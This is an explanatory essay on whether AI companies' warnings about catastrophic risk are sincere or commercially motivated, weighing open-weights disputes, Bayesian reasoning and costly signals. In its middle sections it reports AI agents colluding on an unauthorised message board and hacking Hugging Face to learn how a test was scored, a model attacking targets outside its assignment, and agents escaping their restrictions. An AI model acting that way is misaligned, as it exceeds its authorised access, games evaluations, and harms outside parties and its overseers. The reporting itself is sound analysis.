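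The evidence from 2026 on the gap between open and closed models is mixed. Kimi K3 beat leading American models on some tests in July. But in September it scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to a comparison cited by Kimi's Chinese competitor Xiaomi. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, but that figure compares countries, not open and closed models. None of these scores measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

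If an open model matches a closed model's dangerous ability after three months, governments have only those three months to prepare. But if the open model comes from China, an American rule against publishing weights won't prevent its release, and releasing a similar American model then adds little risk. Amodei accepts part of this point, saying that testing would have to be global to be effective.

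### Who profits from openness

Companies often gain when a product that people use alongside their own becomes cheaper. Suppose a hospital budgets $100,000 a year for an AI system, with $60,000 for access to a model and $40,000 for computing. If the model becomes free, the hospital can spend up to $60,000 more on computing. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent them out, so all four can profit from free models. Shepard (2026) made the same point about Nvidia when the letter appeared. Nvidia would also lose sales under the chip restrictions that Amodei wants.

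Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. Llama's licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so its largest rivals could not freely use a model that Meta called open.

Closed developers have the opposite interest. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that publishing the weights of powerful AI would come to seem obviously unwise, but admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to Fortune (2023). Wilcox argues that Anthropic's attitude to open weights likewise follows from its need to sell access to closed models. All three of Amodei's July proposals would help Anthropic commercially, two by slowing Chinese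 competitors and one by possibly delaying open ones. They would also address the dangers he describes, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't establish whether commercial interest or safety came first.

Changes in a company's position are more informative than interests that stay the same. In December 2023 O'Brien placed Microsoft and Google in the closed camp, opposite Meta and IBM. IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, accused Microsoft of "a classic regulatory capture approach" and said the company had opposed open-source competitors for decades. In 2026 Microsoft helped launch the open-weights letter. It had a large cloud business to protect in both years, but by 2026 more of its customers wanted to run open models.

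EU negotiators agreed on an AI Act that gave open models the lighter treatment Mistral had sought. Less than three months later, Mistral released its best model only as a paid service and announced a partnership with Microsoft, though it continued to publish other models openly. After the success of DeepSeek's open model, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights. OpenAI returned to releasing them months later, in 2025.

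Meta has changed direction on open weights twice. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark and kept the new model's weights private, Axios reported. By then it was competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the best model, and had spent heavily to do so. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for fewer American barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times. Publishing one model and keeping another private is consistent with what LeCun told senators in 2023, and also with Meta deciding case by case based on what it expects to earn from openness.

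LeCun has since left Meta but still argues for openness. He still has a stake in the outcome, because he is involved in Tapestry, a project to train a shared frontier model that countries could adapt (Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). But he also criticised an American ban on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models, comparing it to a ban on the printing press, as TechCentral.ie reported. He would have had little reason to object if he wanted only to handicap closed competitors.

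In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, as The Next Web reported. The purchase gives the leading seller of AI chips control of the main site where people find free models to run on those chips. Hugging Face argued for open models long before Nvidia owned it, so the sale doesn't discredit its earlier arguments. But when it makes submissions to regulators in the future, its owner will have a financial interest in open models, because Nvidia sells more chips when they spread.

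## How far to trust a warning from someone who may profit

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, condemned predictions of AI armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Nvidia sells more chips if companies keep building larger models, so Huang may profit from reassuring people about AI, just as Amodei may profit from alarming them. Since people may profit from either of two opposing claims, a profit motive doesn't show that a claim is false.

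### The argument from motive

People who defend the warnings usually say that having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A roofer who says a roof is about to leak will earn money from the repair, but may still be right. The homeowner can climb up and look, and once she has seen the hole, the roofer's motive no longer matters.

The strongest objection to this defence is that listeners can't check some claims. If the homeowner has no ladder, she has only the roofer's word, and she is right to give it less weight if he says the same thing at every house. Some warnings about AI can be checked. When a company announces that its model has found a flaw in a browser, for example, the browser's maker can confirm it. But if the warning is a forecast that AI may kill everyone within ten years, outsiders can judge the arguments for it but can't check whether it is right.

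Bayes' rule shows how much weight such a warning deserves. The probability of danger after hearing a warning is

p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b],

where p is the probability the listener started with, a is the chance that this speaker would warn if the danger were real, and b is the chance that the speaker would warn if it were not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and a speaker who profits from alarm would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.8 if it were not. The warning raises the listener's estimate to 0.045 ÷ 0.805, or about 5.6%. If another speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, the same warning raises the estimate to 0.045 ÷ 0.235, or about 19%.

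An interested speaker's warning is weak evidence of danger, because the speaker would probably have given it even if there were none, but it is not evidence of safety. The estimate would fall below 5% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, which few critics allege. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that there is nothing to fear because Anthropic may profit from fear.

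Reassurance works the same way. If an executive would call AI safe with probability 0.9 when it is safe and 0.8 when it isn't, his statement lowers a 5% estimate of the probability that AI is unsafe to only about 4.5%.

Repeated warnings can add less evidence than they seem to. If ten interested speakers had separate information and separate motives, and each was 90% likely to warn if the danger was real and 80% likely to warn if it was not, their warnings would together raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 15%. But warnings from ten colleagues who have read the same internal tests and own shares in the same company may count for little more than one warning.

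All these figures are invented, and the dispute is about b, which Sacks in effect claims is high for Anthropic. One way to estimate b is from what people said before they had a company to protect. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic, and the boat-racing example from that year supports him. This suggests that he would have issued some warning without the company. It is less informative about his specific forecasts, such as his September warning about botnets.

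### Which dangers have independent support

The strongest outside evidence is for hacking. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, so readers don't have to take an AI company's word that the break-in happened. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the attack used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

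METR published its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested for similar behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran it in a simulation with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked to. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in September. The institute depends on companies for early access to models, but it doesn't sell one.

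Sceptics can fairly point out that both cases began as hacking exercises. Agents trained and instructed to break into computers went further than they should have. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that an agent doing someone's accounts would do the same. The simulation also left out a safeguard that the released model has, and the Hugging Face agents didn't keep control of anything for long. These cases support rules on securing and monitoring agents, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of human extinction.

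The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the danger exists.

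*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the question more directly. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work related to making a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of the internet group, so the models gave no clear advantage overall, though the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

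The evidence on loss of control and extinction is mostly expert judgement. The International AI Safety Report, published before the summer's hacking incidents, said AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. It also said experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could discuss AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. He has no AI company to protect, so his warning deserves more weight than an executive's. Yoshua Bengio doesn't run a commercial AI company either, so he has no sales motive. But LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, received early money from Jaan Tallinn and Open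 Philanthropy, donors whom critics distrust.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he thinks their fears of AI catastrophe are greatly overblown. All three know how neural networks work, so expertise alone doesn't settle who is right.

Surveys show that other AI researchers share Hinton and Bengio's concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others answered a narrower question about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%.

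A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the respondents were evidently giving rough impressions. About 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take extinction seriously, but its probability estimates are unreliable.

### Conduct that costs something

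A listener who can't check a claim can still look at what the speaker gives up for it. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. An insincere company would avoid the sacrifice, so when a company makes it, the listener should lower their estimate of b. The signal works only if outsiders can see the sacrifice and the company doesn't gain more from the publicity than it loses.

In a recent example, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not reacting to a security incident. WPXI gives the dates as November to January, with a further delay if the safety work isn't good enough by then.

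Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would erase about half its lead.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. The blog still believes there was some delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But even if the delay was real, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic chose to wait or its project was running late.

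Anthropic could reduce this doubt fairly easily, since METR's staff already work inside the company. If they saw the original schedule and the reasons for changing it, they could say so publicly. Tech Trenches raises the same problem with Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the company decides which research counts as exempt safety work, and Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone checks.

The delay did not obviously hurt the share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The index company MSCI added the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy it, so Tech Trenches doesn't credit the whole rise to the essay. Without the delay, the shares might have risen more.

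Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier case. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see that the model wasn't generally available during those months, but not how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing it.

Anthropic's record of keeping its promises is weaker. In September 2023 it promised to define its next level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had defined which abilities would require the next level but had not published the detailed warning tests it originally promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision.

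In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important commitment, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company loses nothing by promising to pause until it has to keep the promise, and Anthropic dropped this one as competition was increasing what it would lose by pausing.

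The reversal doesn't prove the original promise was insincere. If Anthropic believes a less careful rival would take its place, it could sincerely decide that pausing alone makes everyone less safe. But people who cite Anthropic's promises as evidence of its sincerity should count the reversal too. It also gives people less reason to be reassured by Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to think AI couldn't be built safely.

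thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The training delay is evidence against a strict version of that reading, since no rival had to match it. In a later post thezvi reaches a more moderate verdict, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't.

OpenAI has also slowed down, mostly after something went wrong. Axios reported that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept the largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it shelved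 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to do all this. Its agents had attacked another company, Congress was asking questions, and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders fear extinction. But the company gave up sales of a finished model, which is hard to explain if talk of danger is only a way to sell models.

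### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation alarmed Congress, had less to gain from a warning than his employers did. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI.

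*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. His warning was a forecast by someone with inside experience. He revealed no hidden accident or secret document, and he rejects the word "whistleblower".

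Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. These replies are good evidence that some people inside the companies are afraid. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, because a personal estimate doesn't come with a method others can test, and two informed people gave very different numbers.

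The dispute over Coxon's publicity began almost immediately. The Wall Street Journal published its story about his resignation 18 minutes before he announced it. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* reasonably infers that someone had briefed the paper in advance. It also cites the investigator Parker Thayer, who found that the first three people to share Coxon's post with comments were professional advocates, and that all three did so within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

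Amuse on X then lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The third grant listed, of $1.635 million, was for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford's organisation is called the AI Policy Network, and the article doesn't explain how the two are connected. It also acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

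The charge of coordination became more specific when the news site Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. had been working with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires had seen one of the firm's emails. In an interview on Fox News, Bret Baier asked if any third party had helped with the campaign, and Coxon answered, "Not at all," according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

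If the report is right, that answer was misleading at best. Hindustan Times reported that Coxon had also told an interviewer he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. He could have made the decision alone and still had help with the publicity. DEY.'s clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who studies its present harms, so hiring the firm doesn't tie someone to a single cause.

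Another accusation is that Coxon was an activist before he was an AI researcher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, also an AI researcher, calls him a long-time "doomer" who entered the industry and chose his moment to speak. Goertzel points to a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology, and a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding, tries to find how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading danger.

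Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already intending to leave, but Amuse on X, which mostly agrees with Sacks, concedes that the fellowship and the scholarship don't prove it. Coxon did read about AI catastrophe at school, but a former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a friend once failed to persuade him to leave pretraining, according to Hindustan Times. Someone planning to sabotage the industry probably wouldn't spend three years making its models more capable.

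Townhall also reports that 76% of 3,500 sampled accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign. Most X users live outside the United States, so this figure is not especially suspicious.

The publicity campaign explains how so many people heard the warning and is a good reason to ask Coxon more questions, but it doesn't change the evidence about AI. Goertzel himself thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The shares Coxon lost also suggest that he is sincere, though he hopes to work in public communication about AI and may benefit from being famous. Because a sincere person can still be wrong, his sacrifice is stronger evidence that he believes the warning than that the warning is correct.

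### Why a company might warn

A company can have several reasons at once for warning about its own products. They are still worth separating, because each would lead the company to act differently.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Warnings that began before the speaker had anything to sell, continue when they are costly, and match what staff say in private |
| Advertising | Warnings that make the speaker's own product look unusually powerful, and silence about failures that would put customers off |
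| Recruitment | Warnings combined with visible safety practices that appeal to researchers who could work elsewhere |
| Investor relations | Warnings timed to come before share sales, in terms that make the company look more valuable |
| Legal disclosure | Long and cautious lists of risks in documents for investors, from rivals as well as from Anthropic |

Anthropic's prospectus contained warnings because any company that sells shares on Wall Street is legally required to tell investors about the risks. Anthropic spent 93 of its 335 pages on them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market debuts, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

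The law doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's list was so much longer than SpaceX's, or why it included "existential risks to humanity". Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, pointed out that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. But Anthropic's executives had given similar warnings in public for years, and investors might have sued if the prospectus had left them out. The filing repeats those earlier warnings, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence for them.

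thezvi found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and plays the danger down. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic warns of catastrophe to raise its value, because the prospectus would have been an obvious place to do so. But lawyers would also have discouraged dramatic language.

Tech Trenches bases its case for that explanation on dates. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and three days later Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI building its successors. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new Claude model, and his November essay came eleven days after the shares began trading. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned this.

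The dates are weak evidence because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often. A company with 20 such events spread evenly over a year has one about every 18 days, so anything it publishes will fall within about nine days of one. The November essay also appeared after investors had bought $81 billion of shares, too late to raise the price of that sale, though it could still affect the value of the shares that employees and founders kept.

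In 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, raised advertising as an explanation. In *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, he suggested that a sceptic might ask whether Amodei kept predicting that human-level AI was two or three years away to raise Anthropic's valuation. His example was an August 2023 forecast that a model might soon seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. By that loose standard the forecast looks better in late 2026 than when Marcus complained about it, but he is right that such predictions can attract investors whether or not they come true.

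The desire for publicity explains companies' dramatic forecasts better than it explains their disclosures of hacking incidents. KTVU reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July that Claude had broken into three organisations. The news made Claude look capable, but also like a security risk that a bank might not want on its network. Google did not disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies until the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google would have had no reason to wait if companies regarded such incidents as good publicity.

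Amodei writes that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit. He says many candidates joined because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then become more interested in the practice. Coxon also said he joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A company can sincerely hold a belief that helps it hire, but the benefit gives it a reason to keep expressing that belief even if its leaders become less certain.

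Researchers have grounds to complain if the company does little to earn that reputation. Wang and Soni report that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. Critics may find that low for a company whose head of alignment science puts the risk of extinction above 10%. Computing power is an incomplete measure, since some safety work mostly needs people, and the prospectus didn't give Anthropic's total spending on safety.

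Amodei's early work on AI risk and what staff like Hubinger say about their own fears are both consistent with sincere belief. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, but argued that this makes the company's mission hypocritical. In his view, a safety-minded company that builds advanced AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

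Anthropic justifies building the technology it warns about by saying that rivals would build it anyway. If that is true, a company would keep training models whether or not its warnings were sincere, so outsiders can infer little about what Anthropic's leaders believe from its decision to continue.
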